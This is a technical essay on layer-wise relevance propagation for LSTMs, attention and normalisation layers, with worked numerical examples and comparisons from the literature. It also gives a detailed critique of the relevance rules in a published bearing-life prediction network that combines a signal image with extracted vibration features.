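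Multimodal networks multiply signals in several places. LSTM layers multiply signals by gates. In gated fusion, one branch computes a number between zero and one that scales the output of another branch, for instance to reduce the influence of a noisy sensor. Attention between modalities can use a question to compute a weight for each part of a picture. Razzaq and Zhao's bearing network has LSTM layers and an attention mechanism above its fusion layer, so relevance passes through products before it reaches either the image or the features.

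### Gates in an LSTM

At each time step $t$, an LSTM updates its internal state $c_t$ and computes an output $y_t$:

$$c_t = i_t \cdot z_t + f_t \cdot c_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = o_t \cdot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the candidate for new content, usually a weighted sum that the function tanh maps to between −1 and 1. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the state leaves the cell. Each gate is a weighted sum that the sigmoid function maps to between 0 and 1.

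Samek and colleagues list three rules for dividing the relevance $R_p$ of a product between its gate $x_g$ and its signal $x_s$. The last column applies them to a gate of 0.8 and a signal of −0.5, with a relevance of −0.4 to divide:

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example (gate, signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0, −0.4 |
| Proportional | $\frac{x_g}{x_g + x_s} R_p$ | $\frac{x_s}{x_g + x_s} R_p$ | −1.07, 0.67 |
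| Half each | $0.5\, R_p$ | $0.5\, R_p$ | −0.2, −0.2 |

All three rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule goes wrong in the example because the positive gate and the negative signal partly cancel in the denominator. Both portions are therefore larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided, and the signal gets positive relevance although it made the product negative.

The intuition behind signal-take-all is that a gate acts like a connection weight whose value changes with the input. The gate still affects the heatmap indirectly, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the layer above sends little relevance back.

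Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, also derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the weighted sums that enter the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh. With a constant $c$, the relevance of the product is approximately

$$R_p \approx c \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s)$$

The expansion needs a reference point where this expression is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the reference must have $z_s = 0$, and the nearest such point leaves $z_g$ unchanged. The gate's term in the expansion is proportional to the distance between its actual and reference values, which is zero, so the gate receives no relevance.

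The signal's term is $c \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z_g) \cdot z_s$, which overshoots $R_p$ because tanh flattens out. It is 3% too large at $z_s = 0.3$ and about twice $R_p$ at $z_s = 2$. The rule passes on exactly $R_p$ regardless. If a ReLU replaces the tanh, the term equals $R_p$ exactly.

The derivation relies on the gate never being zero while the signal can be. In a plain product of two branch outputs, such as 3 times 4, either factor could be zero. The nearest reference point sets the smaller factor to zero, so that factor would receive all 12 units of relevance, but rescaling the factors could move all 12 to the other. The theory therefore supports signal-take-all for gates, but it gives no stable way to divide relevance when fusion multiplies two branches and neither is a gate.

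### Tests of the three rules

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared the rules on a task with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with one memory cell, to add two marked numbers in a sequence and ignore the rest, and another 50 to subtract the second marked number from the first. The relevance of each marked number should follow its value, with the sign reversed for the subtracted number.

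They also used an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to three words from each sentence, starting with the most relevant, and measured the loss of accuracy. On their scale, 0 is the loss from deleting random words and 100 is the loss from deleting the words that occlusion ranks highest.

| Method | Addition (correlations) | Subtraction (correlations) | Word deletion |
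|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 97 |
| Proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15 |
| Half each | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08, −0.29 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 66 |

The arithmetic tasks may favour signal-take-all a little, because they count relevance on the ignored numbers as an error even though a gate may have to use those numbers to exclude them. The word test does not make this assumption, and the gap is just as wide there. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, a 2018 comparison, also gives gates no relevance and cites earlier evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when gates receive some. Signal-take-all is clearly the best of the three rules for standard LSTMs, though Samek and colleagues caution that other rules can do better on LSTMs with a modified structure.

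Samek and colleagues also use the signal-take-all rule in the question branch of their network for answering questions about pictures. For questions about whether two objects have the same shape, the word that most often ranked among the top three was "shape" with LRP and "object" with gradient times input.

The forget gates determine how far back in time relevance reaches. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that, in a slightly simplified LSTM, content that entered the state several steps ago receives relevance in proportion to its value multiplied by every forget gate since then. If every forget gate is 0.9, 12% remains after 20 steps. The network discounts the content by the same factor in its forward pass, so this decay isn't a fault of LRP. The researchers propose fixing the forget gate at 1 for users who want all time steps treated equally. They also give the other gates only the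 cells' earlier outputs, so that new input enters through the signal alone.

That design avoids the main drawback of signal-take-all, which is that an input receives no relevance for its effect through a gate. This omission can be large in gated fusion. Suppose an image branch outputs 10 and the feature branch sets a gate to 0.9, so the result is 9. With different features, the gate would have been 0.1 and the result 1. Signal-take-all assigns 9 to the image and 0 to the features, even though the features determined whether the result was 9 or 1. The problem is milder in the bearing network, where both modalities can feed the signals as well as the gates, so the heatmap omits only their influence through the gates.

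### Implementation invariance

The half-each rule avoids these zeros, but when a network multiplies more than two factors, it can violate implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same explanations, however they arrange the computation internally. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves this violation. Earlier work had shown that LRP can also violate the requirement when a network rearranges its ReLU neurons.

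Their example is $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. One network computes $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$. In the backward pass, $x_3$ gets 12 and the product $x_1 x_2$ gets the other 12, which it splits into 6 and 6. Another network computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, so $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If the three inputs are the outputs of an image branch, a sound branch and a feature branch, the modality shares are as follows:

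| Order of multiplication | Image (2) | Sound (3) | Features (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (image × sound) × features | 6 (25%) | 6 (25%) | 12 (50%) |
| image × (sound × features) | 12 (50%) | 6 (25%) | 6 (25%) |
| Leave-one-out score, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

A third order would give half of the relevance to the sound. The modality multiplied in last gets the largest share, so a claim that the features account for half of a prediction might only reflect the order in which a programmer wrote the multiplications.

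LRP is meant to explain how a particular network reaches its output, so different explanations are reasonable when two networks detect different patterns on the way. They are much harder to justify here, because the order of multiplication changes nothing that either network has learned. A possible remedy is to rewrite the network in a standard form before applying LRP, as researchers already do when they merge batch normalisation, a rescaling step, into the layer before it. For a chain of products, one could treat all three factors as a single step and give each a third of the relevance. You et al. suggest handling whole attention blocks in a similar way but have not developed a method for it.

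### Attention step by step

Attention is the central operation of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer represents its input as tokens, such as word fragments or patches of an image, each described by a list of numbers called an embedding. From the embeddings, learned weights produce a query for each token that collects information, and a key and a value for each token that supplies it. Writing these as matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the network computes

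$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV$$

The scores $Z$ measure how well each query matches each key, where $d$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores for each query into positive attention weights that add up to one. The output $O$ is the weighted average of the values. In attention between modalities, the queries may come from a question while the keys and values come from a picture.

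Suppose one word of a question attends to two image patches with scores of 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the patches have values of 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · 8 = 5. The word affects this output only through the weights. The patches also affect the weights, through their keys, but they contribute their values as well.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient times input generally fails to conserve relevance here, so it can over- or underrepresent some parts of the attention mechanism. The paper's method, now known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. The output is then an ordinary weighted sum, and LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 3 to the first patch, 2 to the second, and none to the keys and the query. The method can be implemented by marking the weights as constants and running gradient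 times input, without a special backward pass.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AttnLRP*, sends relevance through both factors. It splits the 5 in half, so the values receive 1.5 and 1 and the attention weights also receive 1.5 and 1. A further rule carries the relevance of the weights back through the softmax:

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \Big( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_l R_{A_l} \Big)$$

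For the first patch, this gives 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 2.5) ≈ −0.41. The second patch gets 0 because its score is 0. AttnLRP then splits the −0.41 equally between the word's query and the first patch's key. The relevance is negative because the word shifted attention towards the patch with the lower value.

| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.29 | 1 | −0.21 | 2.09 |
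| Leave-one-out, input set to zero | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out, patch masked out | −3 | 1 | – | – |

CP-LRP conserves the output but assigns the word no relevance, although the output would have been 6 without the word's query. AttnLRP reflects the word's effect but loses more than half of the total relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, trace this loss to the softmax, which produces non-zero weights even when all scores are zero. They compare the loss to the relevance that a bias absorbs.

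The last two rows differ because masking a patch raises the remaining patch's attention weight to 1, while a patch set to zero still receives some attention. Even the sign of a leave-one-out score can therefore depend on how one removes an input.

The zero in the first row is the most important difference for multimodal networks. If questions supply only queries and pictures supply only keys and values, CP-LRP assigns the question no relevance through attention, whatever the question is. The question can still get relevance another way, such as through a residual connection that adds it to the output. When a network instead joins the tokens of both modalities into one sequence, every token also supplies values, so both modalities can receive relevance through attention.

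Arras, Puri and colleagues point out that CP-LRP amounts to signal-take-all, with the attention weights as the gates, and that AttnLRP's product rule splits relevance equally between the two factors. The equal split did no better than chance in the word test with LSTMs, but AttnLRP performs well on many transformers, so a rule's results on one architecture are a poor guide to its results on another.

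### Normalisation layers

Transformers repeatedly normalise their activations by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (LayerNorm). Gradient times input loses almost all the relevance at this step. The inputs 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do 2 and 6, because the division cancels any common factor. Scaling all inputs together therefore has almost no effect on the output, so the relevances of the inputs add up to almost zero, however much relevance arrived from the layer above. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance kept is $1 - \text{Var}/(\varepsilon + \text{Var})$, where Var is the variance of the inputs and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

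They solve this by treating the standard deviation as a constant too. This leaves a linear layer that subtracts the mean, so LRP-0 applies. In the example, the second output is −0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 3 = 1. If it has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive −1 and 3, which conserves the total. AttnLRP also treats normalisation as linear. As with gates, this leaves out one kind of influence. If a layer normalises image and feature activations together, unusually large image activations shrink the features, but the image receives no relevance for that effect.

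### Relevance for token positions

Attention by itself ignores token order, so transformers have to add information about position. Some add a position vector to each embedding. Others, including the Llama language models, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position (rotary encoding). In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods for transformers discard the relevance that belongs to this positional information.

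For position vectors, they use the rule for addition. If an embedding entry of 3 and a position entry of 1 share a relevance of 8, the embedding should receive 6 and the position 2. A heatmap that shows only the embedding's share no longer adds up to the output. For rotary encoding, they assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation, which requires a method that gives queries and keys relevance, such as AttnLRP. They collect the position relevance separately in every layer and add its positive parts to the token's own relevance.

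On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, adding position relevance to AttnLRP raised one deletion score from 0.779 to 0.796. Position relevance alone reached 0.771. In image classifiers, the combined method did better than AttnLRP when the test removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in half the cases when it removed the most relevant first.

These results are good evidence that the discarded relevance carries information, but weaker evidence that the information is about position, because the method assumes that half of the relevance going to a rotated query is positional, whatever the token contains. The results also depend on collecting the positive parts separately in each layer. Without this step, the score fell to 0.759, below that of AttnLRP. Dropping the negative parts also means that the heatmap's values no longer add up to the model's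 output.

### Attention rules compared with leave-one-out scores

You et al. tested how well the rules for attention agree with leave-one-out scores. They first tested implementation invariance in a small trained network with linear attention (attention without softmax), where $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ give the same result. They built one network for each order and gave both the same weights. The networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy.

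The two networks always made the same predictions, but their AttnLRP heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.79. The heatmaps' correlations with the leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, gave identical heatmaps for both networks, but these correlated at −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores. An implementation-invariant method can therefore still disagree with leave-one-out.

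To compare CP-LRP and AttnLRP, they used versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained to judge the sentiment of single sentences (the SST dataset) and whole film reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time to get the leave-one-out scores. They also ran deletion tests, which work like the patch test for images but remove tokens, and measured the gap between the two curves (larger is better).

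| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

(Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the values.)

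CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on single sentences, but hardly better on whole reviews. You et al. attribute the difference to AttnLRP's softmax rule and suggest two mechanisms. When all scores are equal, the attention weights are even by default, yet the rule for products still gives them relevance. When scores are large but similar, the softmax rule accounts only for the effect of small changes, not for the large effect of removing a token altogether. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also drops the equal split of relevance between multiplied signals.

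They then switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in some layers only. On SST, the most effective single-layer change was in layer 10, which raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32. Changing the last six layers raised it to 0.55, slightly more than changing all twelve, while changing the first five raised it only to 0.26. You and colleagues conclude that most of the error arises in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this only in part. The most effective single-layer change there was in layer 9, which raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.28, but changing the last two layers lowered it to 0.20.

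Combining AttnLRP and CP-LRP may work better than using either alone. On SST, using AttnLRP in the first layer and CP-LRP in the other eleven gave a deletion gap of 0.98, larger than the gap for either method.

AttnLRP has stronger results elsewhere. Achtibat et al. report that it was more faithful than earlier methods on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers. You et al. acknowledge its advantage on insertion and deletion measures, though in their own experiments that advantage is small on SST and absent on IMDB. On SST, AttnLRP does better when the most relevant tokens are removed first, while CP-LRP does better when the least relevant are removed first.

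A heatmap correlates well with leave-one-out if it matches the relative sizes of single-token effects, while deletion tests depend only on how it ranks the tokens. If a review calls a film "excellent" three times, leave-one-out may give all three low scores, as it does with redundant modalities, but a heatmap does better in a deletion test if it ranks all three at the top. This probably explains why leave-one-out did less than half as well as either LRP method in the deletion test on whole reviews. Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for inputs that repeat information, although deletion tests have problems too.

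Arras, Puri and colleagues used a third kind of test. They explained why a language model preferred a singular or plural verb and checked whether the subject of the verb was among the two most relevant tokens:

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 69% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 69% | 88% |
| GPT-2 small | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% |

This test rewards a heatmap for pointing to the word that grammar singles out, so it is fair only if the model relies on that word. AttnLRP also did better on the larger BERT and Llama models that Arras, Puri and colleagues tested. They could not explain why the better method depends on the model family, given how similar the models' components are.

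## A worked case: a bearing-life network with a signal image and extracted features

Razzaq and Zhao's bearing network contains nearly every operation discussed so far: convolutions, pooling, residual additions, a concatenation, an LSTM, attention and normalisation. The paper gives a propagation rule for each, so one can trace a prediction back to the signal image and the extracted features.

Bearings cause roughly 40 to 50% of industrial machine failures, and a good prediction of how long one will last lets an operator replace it before it breaks.

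### The recordings and the two inputs

Razzaq and Zhao used two public collections of recordings from bearings that ran until they failed. XJTU-SY, from Xi'an Jiaotong University and an industrial partner, covers 15 bearings, five at each of three combinations of speed and load. PRONOSTIA covers 17. In both, a test rig wore the bearings out quickly under heavy load while two accelerometers, one horizontal and one vertical, sampled the vibration 25,600 times per second. The XJTU-SY rig saved 1.28 seconds of signal every minute.

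In XJTU-SY, the size of the vibration defines the end of a bearing's life. According to *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (2026), each test ran until the largest horizontal or vertical amplitude exceeded ten times its value in normal operation. The network therefore learns to predict how long the vibration will take to grow that large.

For the training labels, Razzaq and Zhao assumed that remaining life falls at a constant rate in XJTU-SY. For PRONOSTIA, they used a nonlinear curve with separate stages. The labels seem to be fractions of the whole life, from 1 for a new bearing to 0 at failure, rather than hours, because the average errors are as small as 0.04. Just before failure, when an engineer most needs an explanation, the prediction is therefore close to zero. Since LRP divides the prediction among the inputs, the relevances should then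 add up to almost nothing.

Razzaq and Zhao make the image from the horizontal accelerometer's signal, which they cut into 1,000-sample windows, each lasting 39 milliseconds, or about 1.4 turns of the shaft at the training speed for XJTU-SY. They rescale the values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the whole dataset, and give each of the image's 64 rows an equal part of that range. They then connect each sample to the next with Bresenham's line algorithm, a standard method for choosing the pixels that best approximate a straight line. During training, they flip some images at random or add noise to them.

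Every window uses the same scale, so the height of the trace shows how strong the vibration is. If the horizontal amplitude grows tenfold by the end of a test, a healthy bearing's trace fills only about six of the 64 rows.

The seven features come from the vertical accelerometer. Two of them, the logarithm of the energy and the dominant frequency, come from a continuous wavelet transform, which measures how well each part of a signal matches short oscillations of various frequencies. The other five are the entropy (a measure of randomness), kurtosis, skewness (a measure of asymmetry), mean and standard deviation of the samples themselves.

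The wavelet transform covers frequencies from a third of the shaft's frequency to three times it, or about 12 to 105 cycles per second for a shaft turning 35 times per second. A 39-millisecond window contains less than half a cycle of the lowest frequency, so the dominant frequency can only be a rough measure at the low end.

For XJTU-SY, Razzaq and Zhao trained the network on three of the five bearings from the first operating condition. They tested it on the other two and on all five from the second condition. They left out the third condition because of limited computing power. For PRONOSTIA, they trained on four bearings from one condition and tested on the remaining 13.

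### From the inputs to a prediction

The image branch has four convolutional layers. Their filters are dilated, so they skip pixels at regular intervals and cover a larger area with the same number of weights. In the first layer, a filter of 5 by 5 weights spans 17 by 17 pixels. The gaps are wide in the early layers and narrow or absent in the later ones.

The network max-pools the image four times, three times with 3 by 3 windows and once with 2 by 2 windows. If the windows don't overlap, the image shrinks by a factor of 54 in each direction, from 64 by 500 pixels to roughly one row of nine positions. Neighbouring positions are then about 4 milliseconds apart in the signal, so any finer detail in a heatmap depends on how the rules carry relevance back through the pooling layers.

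The feature branch has the same structure, but with one-dimensional filters and no real pooling. In both branches, a residual path with two simpler convolutional layers runs parallel to the main path, and the network adds the outputs of the two paths. In the image branch, a resizing step (a "Lambda layer" in the software) makes these outputs the same size.

The fusion branch concatenates the two outputs and passes them through three LSTM layers. Another residual connection adds the concatenated activations to the LSTM's output. The result is normalised, then passes through an attention mechanism with eight heads (attention operations that run in parallel), followed by three linear layers. The last layer has a single neuron, which outputs the prediction.

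The concatenated activations thus feed two operations, the LSTM and the residual connection. In the backward pass, relevance returns from both.

### What the algorithm stores and what it returns

Razzaq and Zhao call their method multimodal-LRP. It stores the activations of every layer in a list during the forward pass. At an Add layer, where a residual path rejoins the main path, it also looks up the input from the residual path. At a Concatenate layer, it records the combined activations.

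This is sensible because the backward pass needs the summands at each addition and the branch each concatenated activation came from. According to the paper, the backward pass splits relevance between the main and residual paths at every Add layer and by modality at the Concatenate layer, then returns one relevance map for the image and one for the features.

The printed pseudocode fails to implement this description in several places. In the forward pass, every ordinary layer takes the most recent activation as its input, so the second branch cannot start from its own data. At an Add layer, the pseudocode stores the sum instead of the two summands.

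The backward pass has a more serious problem at Add layers. It splits the relevance into two parts, then adds both parts to the layer's stored output and continues with the total. If a relevance of 1 arrives at an addition whose output was 5, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 + 5 = 6. The 5 is an activation from the forward pass and should not be added to relevances.

The backward pass in the pseudocode also has no step for Concatenate layers, although it returns two maps. The paper's equations do describe such a step. Razzaq and Zhao show heatmaps for both inputs, so their program must separate the branches somehow, and it probably differs from the pseudocode.

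### Do the printed rules conserve relevance?

The code is public and may differ from the equations too. At least one printed formula looks like a slip. To compute the range of wavelet scales, the paper divides by the sampling frequency, where Razzaq and Zhao (2025), in *CARLE*, an earlier paper on the same problem, correctly divide by the sampling period. The equations as printed are nonetheless the only description of the method in the paper, and a simple test is to send a relevance of 1 into each rule and add up what comes out:

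| Operation | Test case | Relevance passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | a third of the neuron's value comes from its bias | 0.67 |
| Attention | eight heads | 8 |
| Normalisation | inputs of 2 and 6 | 0.25 |
| Addition | any | 1 |
| LSTM | any | 1 |
| Concatenation | 0.5 from the LSTM and 0.5 from the residual path | 0.5 |
| Convolution, $\gamma = 1$ | contributions of 2 and −1 | 0.6 |
| ReLU | activation of 3 | 3 |
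| Max-pooling | any | 1 |
| Resizing | activation of 3 | 3 |

The rules for linear layers and max-pooling are both sound. Razzaq and Zhao call the linear rule the epsilon rule, but its formula has no epsilon, so it is LRP-0, and the missing third goes to the bias. The max-pooling rule is the usual winner-take-all rule, with ties shared equally.

#### Additions and the concatenation

Each input to an addition receives an equal share of the relevance. This conserves the total but ignores how much each input contributed. If the main path adds 9 and the residual path adds 1, each still receives 5 of a total relevance of 10. A path that added nothing would also receive 5.

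In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) compared splitting relevance equally with splitting it in proportion to the summands' absolute values, in an image classifier with many residual connections. Both methods conserve relevance, but after preliminary experiments the researchers chose the proportional split because equal splitting ignores differences in the summands' contributions.

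Splitting relevance equally does limited harm inside a branch, because both paths lead back to the same input. It matters more around the LSTM, where half of the relevance always bypasses the LSTM, no matter how much the LSTM added to the result.

The two halves meet again at the concatenation, where they should be summed, following the second of Bach and colleagues' conditions. The printed rule averages them:

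$$R_{\text{concat}} = \frac{R_{\text{LSTM}} + R_{\text{residual}}}{2}$$

When the addition has split a relevance of 1 into 0.5 and 0.5, the result is therefore 0.5, and half of the relevance is lost. Nyiri and Gibaru instead bring the contributions of the two paths to a common scale and sum them where the residual block begins.

Averaging obviously violates conservation, but it is one of the least harmful errors here. It halves every relevance at that point, so the ranking of the pixels and features and the ratio between the two branches stay the same. The error isn't visible in a heatmap rescaled by its largest value.

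#### Convolutions and ReLU

In the convolutional layers, Razzaq and Zhao use a version of the gamma rule. With $z^+$ for the sum of the positive contributions to a neuron and $z^-$ for the sum of the negative ones, which is itself a negative number, the rule amounts to

$$R_i = x_i \left((1 + \gamma) w_i^+ + w_i^-\right) \frac{R}{(1 + \gamma) z^+ - z^-}$$

The numerators add up to $(1 + \gamma) z^+ + z^-$, but the denominator subtracts $z^-$. The two agree only if there are no negative contributions. In the test case, the numerators are 4 and −1, which sum to 3, but the denominator is 4 + 1 = 5. The neuron passes on 0.8 and −0.2 of its relevance, so 40% is lost. If each of the four convolutional layers in the image branch lost that much, 13% would be left at the pixels.

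The printed formula also omits the factor $x_i$, presumably by mistake, so it could assign relevance even to inputs of zero, which contributed nothing. The paper's general statement of the gamma rule has a different problem, because the extra weight in its denominator is not multiplied by any activation.

Negative inputs are another problem in the feature branch. The gamma rule assumes inputs are zero or positive, but skewness, the mean and the logarithm of the energy can all be negative.

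The ReLU rule does more damage. LRP normally passes relevance through a ReLU unchanged, as Otsuki and colleagues do, because the activation already played its part when the layer above divided its relevance. The printed rule multiplies the relevance by the activation again:

$$R_i = R_j \cdot \max(0, x_i)$$

An activation of 3 triples the relevance, and an activation of 0.1 reduces it by 90%. The error differs from neuron to neuron and compounds over several layers, so it can change which parts of the image appear most relevant. The resizing rule introduces the same error.

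The ReLU rule also makes the size of a branch's relevance arbitrary. Multiplying the activations at one ReLU layer of the image branch by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. The relevances also stay the same under the standard rules, but under the ReLU rule as printed, the relevance reaching the pixels through that layer would become ten times as large.

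#### LSTM, attention and normalisation

Razzaq and Zhao say that a detailed derivation for LSTM and attention layers is beyond the scope of their research, and use simplified rules. For the LSTM, they divide the relevance of each hidden unit in proportion to the absolute weights that connect it to the inputs:

$$R_f = \sum_h \frac{|w_{fh}|}{\sum_{f'} |w_{f'h}|} R_h$$

This formula conserves relevance but leaves out the inputs, the gates and the internal state. If a hidden unit has a weight of 3 from the image branch and −1 from the feature branch, the image gets 75% of the unit's relevance whether the bearing is new or nearly worn out, and even if the image branch outputs zero. The features get 25% with a positive sign, although they pushed the unit's value down.

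The LSTM sits directly above the concatenation, where the rules determine how relevance is split between the modalities. Half of the relevance goes through the LSTM, and the split of that half at each hidden unit is fixed once the network is trained, so it doesn't explain a particular prediction. Better rules were available, since Arras and colleagues had published their tests of the signal-take-all rule in 2019.

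The attention rule uses the attention weights but ignores the values they multiply. In the earlier example with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 8, the two patches contributed 3 and 2 to an output of 5. Splitting the 5 in proportion to the weights alone would assign them 3.75 and 1.25. If the second value were −8, that patch would lower the output but still receive positive relevance. Attention rollout, which also ignores the values, did much worse than CP-LRP and AttnLRP in tests by You and colleagues.

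The attention formula also sums over the eight heads without dividing the relevance among them. The most natural reading is that each head passes on the full amount, so the total grows eightfold. But the formula's indices are inconsistent, and the program may well divide the relevance correctly.

For normalisation, the printed rule divides relevance by a measure of how spread out the activations are. It passes on all of the relevance for inputs of 1 and 3, but only a quarter of it for inputs of 2 and 6, which have the same normalised values. (It would pass on half if the symbol in the formula stands for the standard deviation, as Razzaq and Zhao probably intended, rather than the variance.)

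Because of these errors, the printed rules cannot establish how much the image contributed compared with the features. Rankings within one modality are less vulnerable to these errors, because the rules above the concatenation affect them only indirectly, but the convolution and ReLU rules can still distort them. Comparing the sum of all relevances with the predicted life would have revealed most of the problems, but the paper reports no such comparison.

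### What the heatmaps showed

Razzaq and Zhao present one panel of heatmaps for each dataset and do not say in the text how many predictions they examined. In the signal images, the highest relevance is mostly on complex parts of the trace, such as peaks and fluctuations. Relevance is spread over all seven features, but the standard deviation of the vertical signal has the most in both datasets.

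Razzaq and Zhao conclude that the network bases its decisions on "meaningful and physically relevant features", which they believe makes it more trustworthy. In the abstract, they write that the heatmaps "confirm the interpretability and trustworthiness of predictions". They also suggest using the method for autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and human-robot interaction, and for auditing multimodal systems in general.

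Razzaq and Zhao report no test of faithfulness in the explanation section. They did not, for example, erase the highlighted peaks or replace the standard deviation with a neutral value to see whether the prediction changed. In another experiment they added noise to the inputs, but this measured the stability of the predictions, not the quality of the heatmaps.

Their findings are still plausible. The standard deviation measures the size of the vibration, which determines when a bearing's life is over in XJTU-SY, so almost any accurate model trained on these recordings could be expected to use it. But the findings are also rather uninformative, because one could have predicted them from the way the tests ended.

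CARLE provides some independent support. It predicts bearing life from the same seven features, computed for both sensors, and combines convolutional and LSTM layers with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Razzaq and Zhao explained its predictions with two other methods: LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many slightly altered inputs, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Both methods ranked standard deviation first on both datasets, with dominant frequency next and entropy last.

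Neither method relies on the LRP rules, so this is decent evidence that standard deviation is useful for predicting bearing life in these datasets. It is weaker evidence about the newer network, which has a different architecture and also takes as input an image whose height carries much the same information.

In the CARLE analysis, Razzaq and Zhao compared a prediction from an early stage of wear with one from a late stage. The influence of the standard deviation and the mean grew considerably as the damage progressed, which a single heatmap would not have shown.

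A network that tracks vibration strength should respond to peaks in the image. But the ReLU rule as printed would exaggerate relevance wherever activations are large, and they may well be largest around peaks. The heatmaps could therefore look much the same even if the network used the trace more evenly.

### Each branch has its own sensor

The image comes only from the horizontal accelerometer and the features only from the vertical one. Comparing the branches therefore also means comparing the sensors, and even perfect propagation rules could not separate the effect of the branch from that of the sensor.

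The XJTU-SY rig presses on the bearing horizontally, so the horizontal accelerometer captures more information about wear than the vertical one, according to *RULSurv* (2024). *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) likewise uses the horizontal signal and notes that it matches the direction of the load. The hidden Markov study mentioned above also uses only that sensor. *A comprehensive review on convolutional neural network in machine fault diagnosis* (2020) reports that the vertical signals were also less useful for tracking wear in another collection of run-to-failure recordings.

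Suppose a correct version of LRP gave the image 80% of the relevance. The heatmap would fit the conclusion that pictures of a signal are better inputs than statistics. It would also fit the conclusion that the horizontal sensor is better placed, and that seven statistics of its signal would have done just as well.

The vertical sensor can still be useful, though. CARLE received the standard deviation of both signals, and the vertical one had the most influence on the early-stage predictions that Razzaq and Zhao examined. The imbalance may therefore depend on the stage of wear, which would make it even harder to correct for afterwards.

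Training more networks would settle whether the image itself or the sensor accounts for the larger share. The image and the features could each come from either sensor, and one could train a network several times on each of the four combinations to average out chance differences. The image itself would be responsible if its share stayed high whichever sensor it came from, and the sensor would be responsible if the larger share always went to the input from the horizontal sensor.

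Razzaq and Zhao trained reduced versions of their network, leaving out the dilation, the residual connections or the attention mechanism. None of these versions left out a branch, so the experiments do not show how accurate the network would be with only the image or only the features, which would have been useful to know even without LRP.

### Which claims survive

None of the problems with LRP affect the accuracy of the predictions, because LRP runs after the network has made them. Razzaq and Zhao compared their network with CARLE and with MSIDSN, a network that applies attention to sensor data at several scales. These are the average absolute errors for the second operating condition, which none of the networks saw in training:

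| Dataset | New network | CARLE | MSIDSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| XJTU-SY, 5 bearings | 0.109 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| PRONOSTIA, 7 bearings | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.436 |

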